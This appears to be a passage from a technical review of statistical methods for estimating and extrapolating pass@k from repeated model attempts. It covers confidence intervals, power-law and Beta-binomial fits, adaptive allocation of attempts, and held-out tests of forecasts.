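Suppose the 100 tasks in the example with 30, 20 and 50 tasks are random draws from a wider population. The lower end of the range for pass@10, 0.72, then has a standard error of about 0.048. The error on the upper end, 0.97, is lopsided because pass@10 cannot exceed 1.

A 95% interval can be designed to contain the true pass@10 in at least 95% of evaluations, or to contain the entire identified range in at least 95% of them. The second guarantee is stronger because, as *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) notes, an interval covers the true value at least as often as it covers the whole range.

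When the range is wide, extending each end by 1.645 standard errors is enough for the weaker promise, because the true value cannot be close to both ends at once and so only one end is likely to cause a miss. The stronger promise requires both ends to be right, and extending each by 1.96 standard errors is sufficient. In the example, using a logarithmic scale for the upper end, the interval is about 0.64 to 0.99 with 1.645 standard errors and about 0.63 to 0.99 with 1.96.

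The choice matters more when the range is narrow. If the range shrinks to a point, the true value is at both ends, and extending each end by 1.645 standard errors covers it only 90% of the time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Imbens and Manski (2004) with pointing out that an interval built this way is reliable for any fixed range of positive width, but not across all possible widths. They increase the multiplier from 1.645 towards 1.96 as the range becomes narrow relative to its standard errors. According to *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026), their interval has become a standard tool for single quantities of this kind. Pass@k evaluations need this adjustment because the range can be very wide at n = 16 and almost a point at n = 64.

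These intervals also assume that the errors at each end of the range are approximately normal, which is hard to defend for large n. Computing the ends at n = 64 can require more than 50 digits of precision, but 100 tasks determine a share near one half only to within about 10 percentage points.

Singh and Singh recommend starting from the counts. The evaluator finds a confidence region that contains the whole count distribution with 95% probability, calculates the range for every count distribution in the region, and takes the interval from the lowest value to the highest. This interval covers the entire identified range at least 95% of the time, because it does so whenever the region contains the true count distribution. In the 100-task example, an approximate version of the method gives a pass@10 between about 0.60 and just under 1. Singh and Singh do not implement the method for larger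 n, where searching over all the count distributions is much harder.

Another 2026 paper, Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation is an assumption*, addresses the same combination of problems. Milletarì and Kundu describe it as a study of finite-sample confidence intervals and identification limits for population pass@k, especially when k exceeds the number of attempts.

### A simple interval that is always valid

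Singh and Singh also give an interval, which they call a certificate, that uses only the number of tasks with no successes. It requires neither quadrature nor a normal approximation.

If the tasks are random draws, each has no successes in n attempts with probability R(n). The exact Clopper–Pearson method therefore gives a 95% interval for R(n), from a to b. For any k of at least n,

a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b.

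The upper limit holds because further attempts cannot make a solved task unsolved, so R(k) is never above R(n). For the lower limit, let X = (1 − p)^n be the chance that a task fails all n attempts. The chance that it fails k attempts is X^(k/n), which is a convex function of X when k is at least n. Jensen's inequality then gives

R(k) = E[X^(k/n)] ≥ (E[X])^(k/n) = R(n)^(k/n).

Both limits hold for every difficulty distribution with the same R(n). So whenever R(n) lies between a and b, the certificate contains the whole identified range, including the true value, for all k above n simultaneously.

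In the 100-task example, 30 tasks had no successes, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for R(2) runs from 0.212 to 0.400. With at least 95% confidence, R(10) is therefore between 0.212⁵ (about 0.0004) and 0.400, so pass@10 is between 0.60 and 0.9996. Even without sampling error, the certificate would give 0.70 to 0.998. This is wider than the range of 0.72 to 0.97 because the certificate does not distinguish tasks with one success from tasks with two.

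The lower limit for R(k) soon becomes useless as k grows. Singh and Singh simulated 20,000 evaluations for each of the four datasets, with 16 attempts per task and k = 1,000. For the smaller model on MATH, the median lower limit was about 10⁻³⁸, too low to rule out anything in practice. The upper limits are more informative.

| Model and benchmark | Highest R(1,000) if the n = 16 counts are exact | Median upper limit from the certificate |
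|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.168 | 0.417 |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.076 | 0.275 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.005 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 0.775 | 0.899 |

For the smaller model on MATH, a typical evaluation of this size would support the claim that pass@1,000 is at least 0.58. The certificate at this k would be of almost no use to an evaluator who needs an upper limit instead, for example to show that a thousand attempts will rarely extract dangerous instructions. But if k were only twice n, the lower limit for R(k) would be a², so a = 0.9 would guarantee that at least 81% of the tasks remain unsolved on average.

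## Models used to extrapolate and what each assumes

In the benchmark of 100 tasks, the results from two attempts per task are consistent with any pass@10 between 0.72 and 0.97, so a single estimate requires an assumption beyond the counts. Some methods assume a formula for the pass@k curve, while others assume a shape for F and calculate pass@k from it.

### Extending the pass@k curve

The best-known formula comes from the 2024 experiments by Brown and colleagues. As Schaeffer and colleagues describe it, pass@k followed

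−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are positive constants that differ between models and benchmarks. This is an exponentiated power law, because solving for pass@k gives exp(−a × k^(−b)).

To fit this model, an evaluator estimates pass@k directly for every k up to n. Taking logarithms again gives log(−log pass@k) = log a − b log k, which is linear in log k, so least-squares regression can estimate a and b. The evaluator then puts a larger k into the formula to forecast pass@k. For Pythia-12B on 128 MATH problems, Schaeffer and colleagues report a = 4.113 and b = 0.370, which imply a pass@1 of 0.016, a pass@100 of 0.47 and a pass@10,000 of 0.87.

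The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond n. It also assumes that no task is impossible, since pass@k approaches 1 for any positive b.

Kazdan and colleagues criticise a simpler version that regresses log pass@k on log k. This assumes pass@k = C × k^d, which has no upper limit. In the 100-task example, fitting pass@1 = 0.60 and pass@2 = 0.70 gives 0.6 × k^0.222, which forecasts a pass@10 of 1.001. Kazdan and colleagues often got impossible values like this and capped them at 1. They attribute this regression to Brown and colleagues, but the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues give has a second logarithm and can't exceed 1. For the same two points, it forecasts a pass@10 of 0.857.

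The other objections apply to both versions. The points are dependent and have unequal variances, as already described, and some benchmarks may not follow a power law at all. Even where a power law holds at large k, a different term may dominate at the values of k the evaluator can observe.

To see how that last problem arises, suppose the failure rate is

R(k) = 0.98/(k + 1) + 0.02/(k + 1)^(1/4).

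In this example, 98% of a benchmark's tasks have a per-attempt success probability p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 2% come from a much harder group. At k = 16, the first group contributes 0.058 to the failure rate and the harder group contributes 0.010. The harder group contributes more only after about 180 attempts. Extending a straight line on logarithmic axes through the failure rates at k = 8 and k = 16 gives a predicted failure rate of 0.0003 at k = 10,000, but the true rate is 0.0021, nearly seven times as high.

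Better regression methods could account for the dependence and the unequal variances, but not for a term that has barely appeared in the data. Kazdan and colleagues concede that power-law fitting might work better for developers who can collect far more samples.

### How a power law can arise from the hardest tasks

It is surprising that the average failure rate follows a power law, because the chance of failing all k attempts at any one task is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt, and this falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to tasks with very small p. Each attempt removes mostly easier tasks from the unsolved group, so the average failure rate falls by a smaller fraction each time.

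Let f be the density of F, and suppose that near p = 0 it is approximately D × p^(α − 1) for some constants D and α. The residual failure is

R(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

When k is large, tasks with p far above 1/k contribute almost nothing, because (1 − p)^k is at most e^(−kp). For the tasks that still matter, p is small enough to replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then gives

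R(k) ≈ ∫ e^(−u) × D × (u/k)^(α − 1) × du/k = D × k^(−α) × ∫ u^(α − 1) e^(−u) du.

The last integral, from zero to infinity, is the gamma function Γ(α), a constant that does not depend on k. Therefore

R(k) ≈ D × Γ(α) × k^(−α).

If the tasks' per-attempt success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, D and α are both 1, and the approximate failure rate after k attempts is 1/k, close to the exact 1/(k + 1). If α is 1/2, an evaluator needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the failure rate by a factor of ten.

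Schaeffer and colleagues work out the large-k behaviour for several shapes of F.

| Difficulty distribution | Failure at large k |
|---|---|
| Every task has the same p | (1 − p)^k |
| Evenly spread between 0 and θ | 1/(θk) |
| Beta with parameters α and β | [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × k^(−α) |
| Density proportional to 1/p between a and b, with a above 0 | Proportional to (1 − a)^k / k |

Only the second and third rows give power laws. In the first and last rows, no task has p near zero, so the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues use this to explain an exception in data on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a harmful request). The success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, and every prompt in the set succeeded within the attempts allowed.

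When the failure rate R(k) is small, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to it, so the tail produces the law that Brown and colleagues found, with b = α. But the approximation is poor over much of the range where people fit the curve. For Pythia-12B at k = 100, the fitted value of −log(pass@k) is 0.75, which implies a failure rate of 0.53. The derivation therefore explains the behaviour at very large k better than the whole curve.

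Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that power-law failure implies a power-law density near zero. The proof requires a well-behaved density and no impossible tasks. If a share π of tasks is impossible, R(k) levels off at π regardless of the other tasks. On a fixed benchmark with no impossible tasks, failure falls exponentially once k is well above 1/p for the task with the smallest p. A power law can therefore describe a fixed benchmark only over a limited range of k.

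### Fitting the tail with bins

This explanation suggests estimating F first and then calculating the curve from it. A common choice for F is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). Here α is also the tail exponent. A small α puts many tasks near p = 0, and a small β puts many near p = 1.

Fitting a Beta directly to the observed pass rates c/n fails when some tasks have no successes, because the density at exactly zero is usually either zero or infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues get around this by using bins. Kazdan and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

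1. Set an upper limit θ for p, equal to (n + 1)/n times the highest observed pass rate, and rescale the Beta to run from 0 to θ.
2. Divide the possible pass rates into bins on a logarithmic scale and count the tasks in each. Tasks with no successes fall into the lowest bin.
3. Choose the α and β that make the observed bin counts most probable.
4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution to get pass@k.

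Schaeffer and colleagues used the fit mainly to estimate the exponent of the power law. Kazdan and colleagues added the last step in this form to compare its forecasts with their own.

Kazdan and colleagues object that the rule for θ comes from the theory of uniform distributions and has no justification for a scaled Beta. Schaeffer and colleagues had found a scale parameter critical for a good fit, because for most of their models even the easiest tasks had p of only about 0.01 or 0.1. Kazdan and colleagues found that the scale parameter did not improve predictions. They also simulated 10,000 evenly spread tasks with 100 attempts each, and the binned fit put too much weight on low values of p.

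Another weakness is that the bins use each task's observed pass rate as if it were the true p. Suppose every task has p = 0.02 and gets 100 attempts. About 13% of tasks will have no successes and fall into the bin for p below 0.01, so the fit shows a difference in difficulty that is due only to chance.

### The Beta-binomial model

Kazdan and colleagues avoid this by fitting the success counts themselves. If p follows a Beta distribution and the attempts are independent given p, the probability of c successes in n attempts is

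C(n, c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the Beta-binomial distribution. The fit multiplies these probabilities over all tasks and finds the α and β that make the product largest. A task with no successes needs no special treatment, and different tasks can have different numbers of attempts.

Singh and Singh give the forecast in closed form:

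R(k) = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

For whole numbers of attempts this is a product of k fractions,

R(k) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × ... × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

Each fraction is the chance that a task fails again after failing every attempt so far. After j failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is α/(α + β + j), which shrinks as failures accumulate but never reaches zero. The model assumes, before it is fitted to any data, that there is no group of impossible tasks.

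The model also uses the same two parameters for easy and hard tasks, so the easy ones can determine the forecast for the hard ones. Suppose 99% of tasks have p = 0.5 and 1% have p = 0.001. The Beta distribution that best fits these values has α and β both between 9 and 10, because nearly all the tasks have p = 0.5. It predicts that fewer than one task in a trillion will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, when the true share is 0.37%.

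Unlimited attempts on a fixed benchmark would not correct the error that comes from assuming a Beta distribution. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their fit converges to the Beta under which the true success probabilities are most likely. They note that the resulting forecast may still differ from the true pass@k, because a Beta may not capture how the benchmark's success probabilities are distributed. With unlimited attempts, the direct estimate would be exact.

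### Directing attempts to the hardest tasks

Tasks that the system nearly always solves reveal little about failure at large k. Kazdan and colleagues therefore combine the Beta-binomial fit with a rule for choosing which task to attempt next:

1. Find the smallest number of successes that any task has.
2. Among the tasks with that number, choose the one with the fewest attempts, breaking ties at random.
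3. Attempt it once, record the result, and repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Fit α and β to the successes and attempts on all tasks, and calculate pass@k.

At first, this means sweeping through the unsolved tasks, with one attempt at each. In the 100-task example, the first sweep takes 100 attempts and leaves about 40 tasks unsolved. The second takes about 40 attempts and leaves about 30 unsolved, and the third takes about 30. The three sweeps take about 170 attempts in total, compared with 300 for three attempts at every task.

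The shares of tasks still unsolved after each sweep directly estimate R(1), R(2) and R(3), which determine the first three moments of F. The sweeps therefore identify everything that three attempts at every task would, so the savings do not come from the Beta assumption. The estimate of pass@3 is just as precise, although the estimate of pass@1 now uses only one attempt per task. With the original budget of 200 attempts, the evaluator could expect to finish a fourth sweep.

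Beyond the last completed sweep, the forecast again depends on the model. Singh and Singh recommend assessing the allocation and the extrapolation together if the Beta assumption may be wrong.

Choosing tasks by their results would bias a simple average of pass rates, but it does not bias the likelihood in the same way. The rule depends only on past outcomes, so once those are known, the probability of choosing a particular task next does not depend on α or β. This probability therefore cancels out when the analyst compares the likelihoods of two pairs of parameters.

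The same reasoning applies to stopping rules. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their jailbreaking data came from attempts made in batches of 60 until one succeeded or the total reached 10,000. They suggest replacing the Beta-binomial with a Beta-negative-binomial model, which describes the number of failures before a success, with a correction for the maximum. But both models give the same fit for the same recorded successes and attempts, because their likelihoods differ only by a factor that does not contain α or β. Stopping at a success does distort methods that start from observed pass rates, such as the binned fit, because it makes those rates too high on average.

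To justify concentrating on hard tasks, Kazdan and colleagues calculate the best allocation for a simpler estimator, supposing that the evaluator already knows every p. The number of attempts at a task should be proportional to

√[p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)].

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005 for pass@1,000. It is zero at p = 0, because attempts at an impossible task always fail. However, an evaluator does not know which tasks are impossible, and the practical rule keeps giving them attempts. If even one task is impossible, the lowest success count stays at zero, and every task that has been solved once gets no further attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this case from their convergence proof by assuming that every p is above zero.

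Those extra attempts can be useful, since only a long run of failures can separate an impossible task from a merely hard one. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with a benchmark in which half the tasks have p = 0.3 and half are impossible, so pass@k can never exceed 0.5. Their forecasts were too high when every task received the same number of attempts. The error is severe with two attempts per task, where a Beta distribution with α = 0.70 and β = 3.97 reproduces the expected counts exactly but forecasts a pass@1,000 of 0.98.

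Adaptive allocation helps most when there are a few hard tasks among many easy ones. If most tasks are hard, few drop out after an early success, so it spreads attempts almost evenly.

### Learning a prior from all the tasks

A Beta fitted to the whole benchmark can also serve as the prior for each task, an approach known as empirical Bayes. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues use it in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*. They update the prior with each task's own results, then average the updated predictions.

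After c successes in n attempts, a Beta prior with parameters α and β becomes a Beta with parameters α + c and β + n − c. The chance that the next k attempts at that task all fail is then

B(α + c, β + n − c + k) / B(α + c, β + n − c).

Fitting the prior to the data differs from the default of Hariri and colleagues, who use the same uniform prior for every task and benchmark. In the 100-task example, the best-fitting Beta has α = 3/7 and β = 2/7. For a task with two failures, it gives a 53% chance of at least one success in ten more attempts, while a uniform prior gives 77%. The fitted prior gives a lower chance because it is fitted to the other tasks too, where failures tend to repeat.

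Bowyer and colleagues likewise note that a separate Bayesian estimate for each question is easy to turn into an interval for that question's pass@k, but that a single figure for the whole dataset needs a hierarchical model. Learning from other tasks makes the estimates more stable but doesn't supply the missing information about F, and the analyst still chooses the prior's family.

Verine and colleagues extend the family with zero inflation, which adds a separate share π of impossible tasks to the Beta. The failure forecast becomes

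R(k) = π + (1 − π) × B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

The fit works as before, except that the probability of no successes is now R(n) from this formula, and the probability of any other count is (1 − π) times its Beta-binomial value. Verine and colleagues tested their approach on three sets of programming tasks, including CodeContests and HumanEval. They found zero inflation particularly informative in a setting where many success probabilities were at or near zero. Kazdan and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which a fraction of tasks have p = 0.

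The estimated π can look more certain than it is. A task with p = 0.000001 is solvable, but it behaves like an impossible task at any k that most evaluators care about. The model separates the two groups only by assuming that the Beta's shape holds at very small p, where almost every task has no observed successes.

### Several exact fits to the same 100 tasks

In the 100-task example, 30 tasks had no successes, 20 had one and 50 had two. The average p is therefore 0.6 and the average p² is 0.5. A Beta with α = 3/7 and β = 2/7 has exactly these averages, so it reproduces all three counts. Its failure forecast is

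R(10) = 2/5 × 9/12 × 16/19 × ... × 65/68 = 0.151,

which makes pass@10 about 0.85.

Another model assumes that some tasks are impossible and the rest are equally hard. Fitting it gives the distribution at the lower end of the range, with 28% of tasks impossible and p = 5/6 for the rest. The fit also reproduces the counts exactly, but it forecasts a pass@10 of 0.72.

A zero-inflated Beta distribution connects these two models. It has three parameters, but the shares of tasks with zero, one and two successes give only two independent numbers. An analyst can therefore assume that anywhere from zero to 28% of tasks are impossible and still find a Beta distribution for the remaining tasks that matches the observed shares exactly.

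| Impossible share | Remaining tasks | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Beta, α = 3/7, β = 2/7 | 0.700 | 0.747 | 0.849 | 0.944 |
| 10% | Beta, α = 2/3, β = 1/3 | 0.700 | 0.744 | 0.828 | 0.884 |
| 20% | Beta, α = 3/2, β = 1/2 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 0.787 | 0.800 |
| 28% | All have p = 5/6 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.720 | 0.720 |

The models in every row assign the observed counts the same likelihood, so no measure of fit can rank them. Penalising extra parameters does not help either, since the models in the first and last rows have two each. A perfect fit is weak evidence for any of these models because each is flexible enough to match the counts even if it is wrong.

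With more attempts per task, an analyst can reject a Beta that fits badly. Sixteen attempts give 16 independent proportions, which a Beta often cannot match with only two parameters. But even when a model fits, other distributions produce the same counts and can give different forecasts.

The Beta's higher forecast depends on details that two attempts cannot reveal. The fitted Beta distribution puts about 13% of the tasks below p = 0.05 and 2.4% below p = 0.001. These shares were not observed directly; they follow from the formula for the Beta density once the analyst has matched two averages. Because of them, the Beta forecasts a gain of another 9.5 percentage points between k = 10 and k = 100, while the model with 28% impossible tasks forecasts no further gain.

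In this example, the choice of prior would determine whether more sampling is worth paying for. Verine and colleagues propose ΔPass, a measure of how much a system's results could improve with further attempts, and they tie its interpretation to the fitted prior.

An evaluator's knowledge of the tasks may favour one model. If some tasks have faulty tests, or need more memory than the system is allowed, a group of impossible tasks is plausible. If the system has solved every task at least once in earlier runs with the same settings, the pure Beta is easier to defend. The two models also give different predictions for a third attempt at the 30 unsolved tasks. The pure Beta predicts that it would solve about five, while the other model predicts about two.

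### Assuming less than a full model

An evaluator who knows something about F but not its whole shape can recalculate the range for pass@10 using only the distributions that satisfy a limited assumption, instead of choosing a model. In the 100-task example, assuming that every task has p of at least 0.05 raised the lower end of the range from 0.72 to 0.81.

Assuming a floor on p for every task is often too strong. It may be more reasonable to cap the share of tasks that are impossible or nearly so, for example by assuming that at most 10% have p below 0.05. The cap has to include the nearly impossible tasks. If it covered only tasks with p = 0, another 18% could have p = 0.000001, which would keep pass@10 almost exactly at 0.72.

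Suppose at most 10% of tasks have p below 0.05. The lowest pass@10 occurs when that 10% have p = 0. The remaining 90% must then have an average p of 0.6/0.9 = 0.667 and an average p² of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, so the variance of p among them is 0.111. To make failure as high as possible, as many of them as these averages allow should have p = 0.05, with the rest at a single higher value. The averages allow 22.6% of the remaining tasks to have p = 0.05, and the others then have p = 0.847. After ten attempts, the failure rate is

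0.10 + 0.90 × 0.226 × 0.95^10 = 0.222,

since the tasks with p = 0.847 contribute almost nothing. Pass@10 is therefore at least 0.78.

| Assumption about the 100 tasks | Range for pass@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72–0.97 |
| At most 20% of tasks have p below 0.05 | 0.75–0.97 |
| At most 10% of tasks have p below 0.05 | 0.78–0.97 |
| No task has p below 0.05 | 0.81–0.97 |
| No task has p above 0.95 | 0.72–0.95 |

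As before, these limits on hard tasks do not change the highest possible pass@10. Lowering it requires an assumption about the easy tasks. For example, if a random fault ruins 5% of attempts on every task and the evaluator counts these as failures, no task can have p above 0.95. The distribution that gives the highest pass@10 then has 46.7% of tasks at p = 0.2 and the rest at 0.95, which lowers the maximum from 0.97 to 0.95.

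## Testing a forecast against attempts that were held back

Different models can fit the same 100-task results perfectly and still forecast anything from 0.72 to 0.85 for pass@10. One way to choose between them is a held-out test. The analyst fits each model to a few attempts per task, forecasts pass@k for a larger k, and checks which forecast comes closest to a direct estimate from further attempts that the fit did not use.

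### How to run the test

The evaluator needs many more attempts per task than the fit will use. The test then runs as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, choose the models, the fitting budgets, the values of k and the measures of error.
2. For each task, pick n recorded attempts at random for fitting and hold back the rest.
3. Fit each model to those n attempts and forecast pass@k.
4. Estimate pass@k directly from the attempts held back, and compare.
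5. Repeat with other random splits and other values of n.

The first step matters because an analyst has many options, such as the prior, the bins and the range of k used in a regression. Someone who tries ten combinations and reports the best has in effect fitted the model to the held-back attempts too.

*From Discovery to Decision* (2026), a study of voting among repeated model answers, predicts how many calls a system can save by ending a vote early. It bases the predictions on calls that do not appear in the test runs, then compares the average error with a stated tolerance of 3 percentage points. On one set of mathematics problems, no average error exceeded 0.19 points.

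For pass@k, the number of attempts held back per task should be well above k. If it equals k, each task contributes only a 0 or a 1 to the reference value, and on a benchmark of 128 tasks the standard error from attempt noise can reach 0.044. Holding back ten times as many attempts as k keeps that error below about 0.012. Repeating the random split shows how much the forecast depends on which attempts were used in the fit, but even a hundred splits test the forecast on only one benchmark.

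The evaluator should report both the error in pass@k and the ratio of the forecast failure rate to the measured failure rate, because the two can give opposite impressions. Including a trivial forecast, such as pass@k = 1, also helps, because a model that is no more accurate than that has shown little predictive skill.

### The comparison by Kazdan and colleagues

Kazdan and colleagues ran the largest published test of this kind. They used existing records of 10,000 attempts per task on CodeContests, MATH and AdvBench (a set of adversarial prompts), with three to six models for each dataset. They forecast pass@k for k from 10 to 1,000 and measured the mean squared error against pass@k calculated from the full records.

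The paper is inconsistent about how many attempts it uses to fit the forecasts. It gives 1 to 100 attempts per task in one place and 10 to 1,000 attempts in total in another, while its main comparison uses 10,000 in total. On a benchmark of 128 tasks, 10,000 attempts is about 78 per task, so forecasting pass@1,000 means extrapolating to roughly 13 times as many attempts per task as were used for fitting.

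Their own method, a Beta-binomial fit with adaptive allocation, had the lowest error for nearly all budgets and values of k. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods', so its typical error was less than a third as large. The binned Beta fit consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. Regression on the logarithm of pass@k did particularly badly and often forecast pass rates above 1.

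Capping those forecasts at 1 before calculating the error makes the regression look more accurate than it is. If the true pass@1,000 is 0.97, a forecast of 1 has a squared error of only 0.0009, even though it implies that every task will be solved.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, only the Beta-binomial fit used adaptive allocation, while the other methods used the same number of attempts for every task. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of the allocation is hard to isolate on these datasets. Second, the reference values include the attempts used for fitting. With equal allocation this hardly matters, since 78 attempts are less than 1% of a task's record.

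With adaptive allocation, the overlap between the fit and the reference can be large, as on GSM8K, which has a single very hard task. The allocation rule keeps the number of successes about equal across tasks, and one success takes over 700 attempts on the hard task but fewer than five on each easy one. More than half of a total budget of 10,000 attempts would therefore go to the hard task. The fit would then already contain most of the reference's evidence about that task, which is the only one that matters at k = 1,000.

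### A simulation in which the model was right

A simulation by Kazdan and colleagues separates the effect of the model from that of the allocation. They drew success probabilities for 64 tasks uniformly between 0 and 1, used 256 attempts in total, and forecast pass@1,000. The typical errors in brackets are root mean squared errors.

| Model | Same number of attempts per task | Adaptive allocation |
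|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 (0.4 points) | 0.000006 (0.2 points) |
| Binned Beta | 0.030204 (17 points) | 0.002609 (5 points) |

The choice of model made far more difference than the allocation. With equal allocation, replacing bins with the Beta-binomial likelihood cut the mean squared error by a factor of almost 1,800. Adaptive allocation cut the error by a factor of about three for the Beta-binomial fit and twelve for the binned fit.

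But an even spread is itself a Beta distribution, with α = β = 1, so the simulation tests how well the Beta-binomial fit works when its assumption is true. With four attempts per task, a benchmark where 11% of tasks are impossible, 51% have p = 0.355 and 38% have p = 0.845 would produce the same expected counts as an even spread. Given enough tasks, the fit would again forecast a pass@1,000 of 0.999, but the true value would be 0.889. The squared error would be 0.012, about 2,000 times the best figure in the table.

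Kazdan and colleagues also simulated 32 settings using scaled Beta distributions and the similar Kumaraswamy distributions. The shape of F varies across these settings, but the density near zero is always proportional to a power of p, as it is for a Beta, and no task is impossible. These simulations are therefore a mild test of the part of F that matters most at large k.

In the evenly spread population, the failure rate at k = 1,000 is 0.001, so the trivial forecast of 1, which requires no attempts, would have a mean squared error of 0.000001. If the target is pass@1,000 for the 64 tasks drawn, the error is about 0.000009, because those tasks occasionally include a very hard one. For both targets, the trivial forecast does about as well as the Beta-binomial fit. The simulation is good evidence against the binned fit, but it doesn't show that the Beta-binomial fit can forecast how many tasks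 will remain unsolved.

### Small errors in pass@k and large errors in failure

Singh and Singh tested how such a forecast can fail, using the same four datasets as for their assumption-free ranges. They fitted a Beta-binomial model to the exact counts expected from 64 attempts per task and forecast R(1,000). Because these counts contained no sampling error, any large forecast error comes from the assumed Beta shape.

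| Model and benchmark | Reference R(1,000), with 95% interval | Beta-binomial forecast | Forecast divided by reference | Error in pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 0.066 (0.060–0.071) | 0.087 | 1.33 | −2.2 points |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 0.030 (0.027–0.034) | 0.043 | 1.43 | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.0021 (0.0009–0.0038) | 0.00001 | 0.005 | +0.2 points |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 0.681 (0.670–0.691) | 0.723 | 1.06 | −4.2 points |

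In three cases, the forecast failure rate is between 4.5% and 29% above the upper end of the reference interval. On GSM8K, it is less than 1/85 of the lower end, because the easy tasks determine the fitted shape, which puts almost no weight on tasks as hard as the single hard one.

Squared error in pass@k would rank these forecasts very differently. GSM8K has the smallest squared error of the four, about 400 times smaller than that of CodeContests. When true pass@k is 0.998, a forecast that is too high can be off by at most 0.2 percentage points, however badly it misjudges the failure rate. For a million tasks like those in GSM8K, the forecast implies that about 10 would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts each, while the reference implies about 2,100.

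The two papers are therefore compatible. Kazdan and colleagues found that the Beta-binomial fit had the smallest error in pass@k among the methods they compared. Singh and Singh compared one method with a reference value and found large errors in the failure rate. The best available method can still be wrong by a factor of 200 about the tasks that remain unsolved. Singh and Singh did not test the rival methods or adaptive allocation, which might have done better on GSM8K, and they say their results neither validate nor refute Beta-binomial forecasting in general.

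Which error matters depends on the decision. An error of 0.2 points is negligible if an evaluator wants to know whether 1,000 attempts will solve most of a benchmark. The ratio is the relevant figure for estimating how many failures a large deployment will have to handle.

### Tasks that the system never solved

The reference value is also an estimate. On CodeContests, R(1,000) is 0.713 if the 87 never-solved tasks are treated as impossible, but 0.678 if half a success and half a failure are added to every task's record. The table above uses the second method, and its interval for R(1,000) does not include 0.713.

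Assuming half a success in about 10,000 attempts gives each of the 87 tasks a p of 0.00005, or about a 5% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Across the 87 tasks, this adds about four expected solves that do not appear in the data.

The first value has an advantage at k = 1,000, although Singh and Singh treat the two as different conventions. With 10,000 attempts, the standard estimator can be used at this k, and it does not require a value of p for any task. It counts a never-solved task as a failure in every group of 1,000 attempts. This may be slightly wrong for a particular task, but the estimator is unbiased across the benchmark because it gives other hard tasks correspondingly more credit when they happen to be solved. Its value here is at most 0.01 below 0.713, and its standard error from attempt noise is at most 0.012, so 0.678 is probably too low.

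The Beta-binomial forecast of 0.723 is only about 1% or 2% higher than the direct estimate, not 6% too high. Singh and Singh call the closer agreement partly an artefact of treating unsolved tasks as impossible, but the unbiased estimate suggests that most of the agreement is real.

For k above 10,000, no such check exists, and the way unsolved tasks are treated determines the forecast. At k = 100,000, setting p to zero for the 87 unsolved tasks gives a failure rate of 0.62, while adding half a success to each gives 0.004. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) models benchmarks like this as having a core of tasks that no amount of sampling will solve. CodeContests may well have such a core, but 10,000 failures on each of the 87 tasks do not show which ones belong to it. Kazdan and colleagues note that they cannot measure success probabilities below about 0.0001 with their data, which limits how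 far they can test any forecast.

### What a passed test supports

A forecast that passes this test has worked for one system, on one kind of task, and for one extrapolation from n attempts to k. Applying the result to a different system, kind of task, or extrapolation requires more evidence or another assumption.

A new version of the system may have a different difficulty distribution. In the fine-tuning comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, the observed pass rate rose on 291 of 507 business tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Some of these changes are noise, but fine-tuning clearly did more than raise every task's pass rate by the same amount. A Beta distribution that fit the original model's pass rates well might not fit those of the fine-tuned model.

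Testing on new tasks raises a similar problem, especially when a few hard tasks account for most of the failure. One of the 127 GSM8K tasks was very hard. If the tasks are random draws, the 95% interval for the share of such tasks in the wider population runs from 0.02% to 4.3%. A method could pass or fail on another 127 tasks just because that sample contained none of these very hard tasks or four of them. Verine and colleagues also found that patterns differed between programming benchmarks, and that including an explicit share of impossible tasks was most useful where many success probabilities were near zero.

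Test results are hardest to extend to larger k, because different tasks matter at different k. A forecast from 10 attempts to k = 100 mostly tests whether the forecasting model estimates the right number of tasks with p around 0.01. A forecast from 100 attempts to k = 1,000 depends on tasks with p around 0.001, which nearly always fail all 100 attempts in the first test. Passing the first test is therefore limited evidence about the second, even though both forecasts go ten times beyond the data. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher than they could test.

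It would be reasonable to use a forecasting method a little beyond the tested range if it had forecast failure accurately for many systems and kinds of task, and its errors had not grown with k. We do not yet have that evidence. Both papers rely on existing records of 10,000 attempts per task, and the four cases that Singh and Singh examined all use Llama-3 models.

### Newer models and agent tasks

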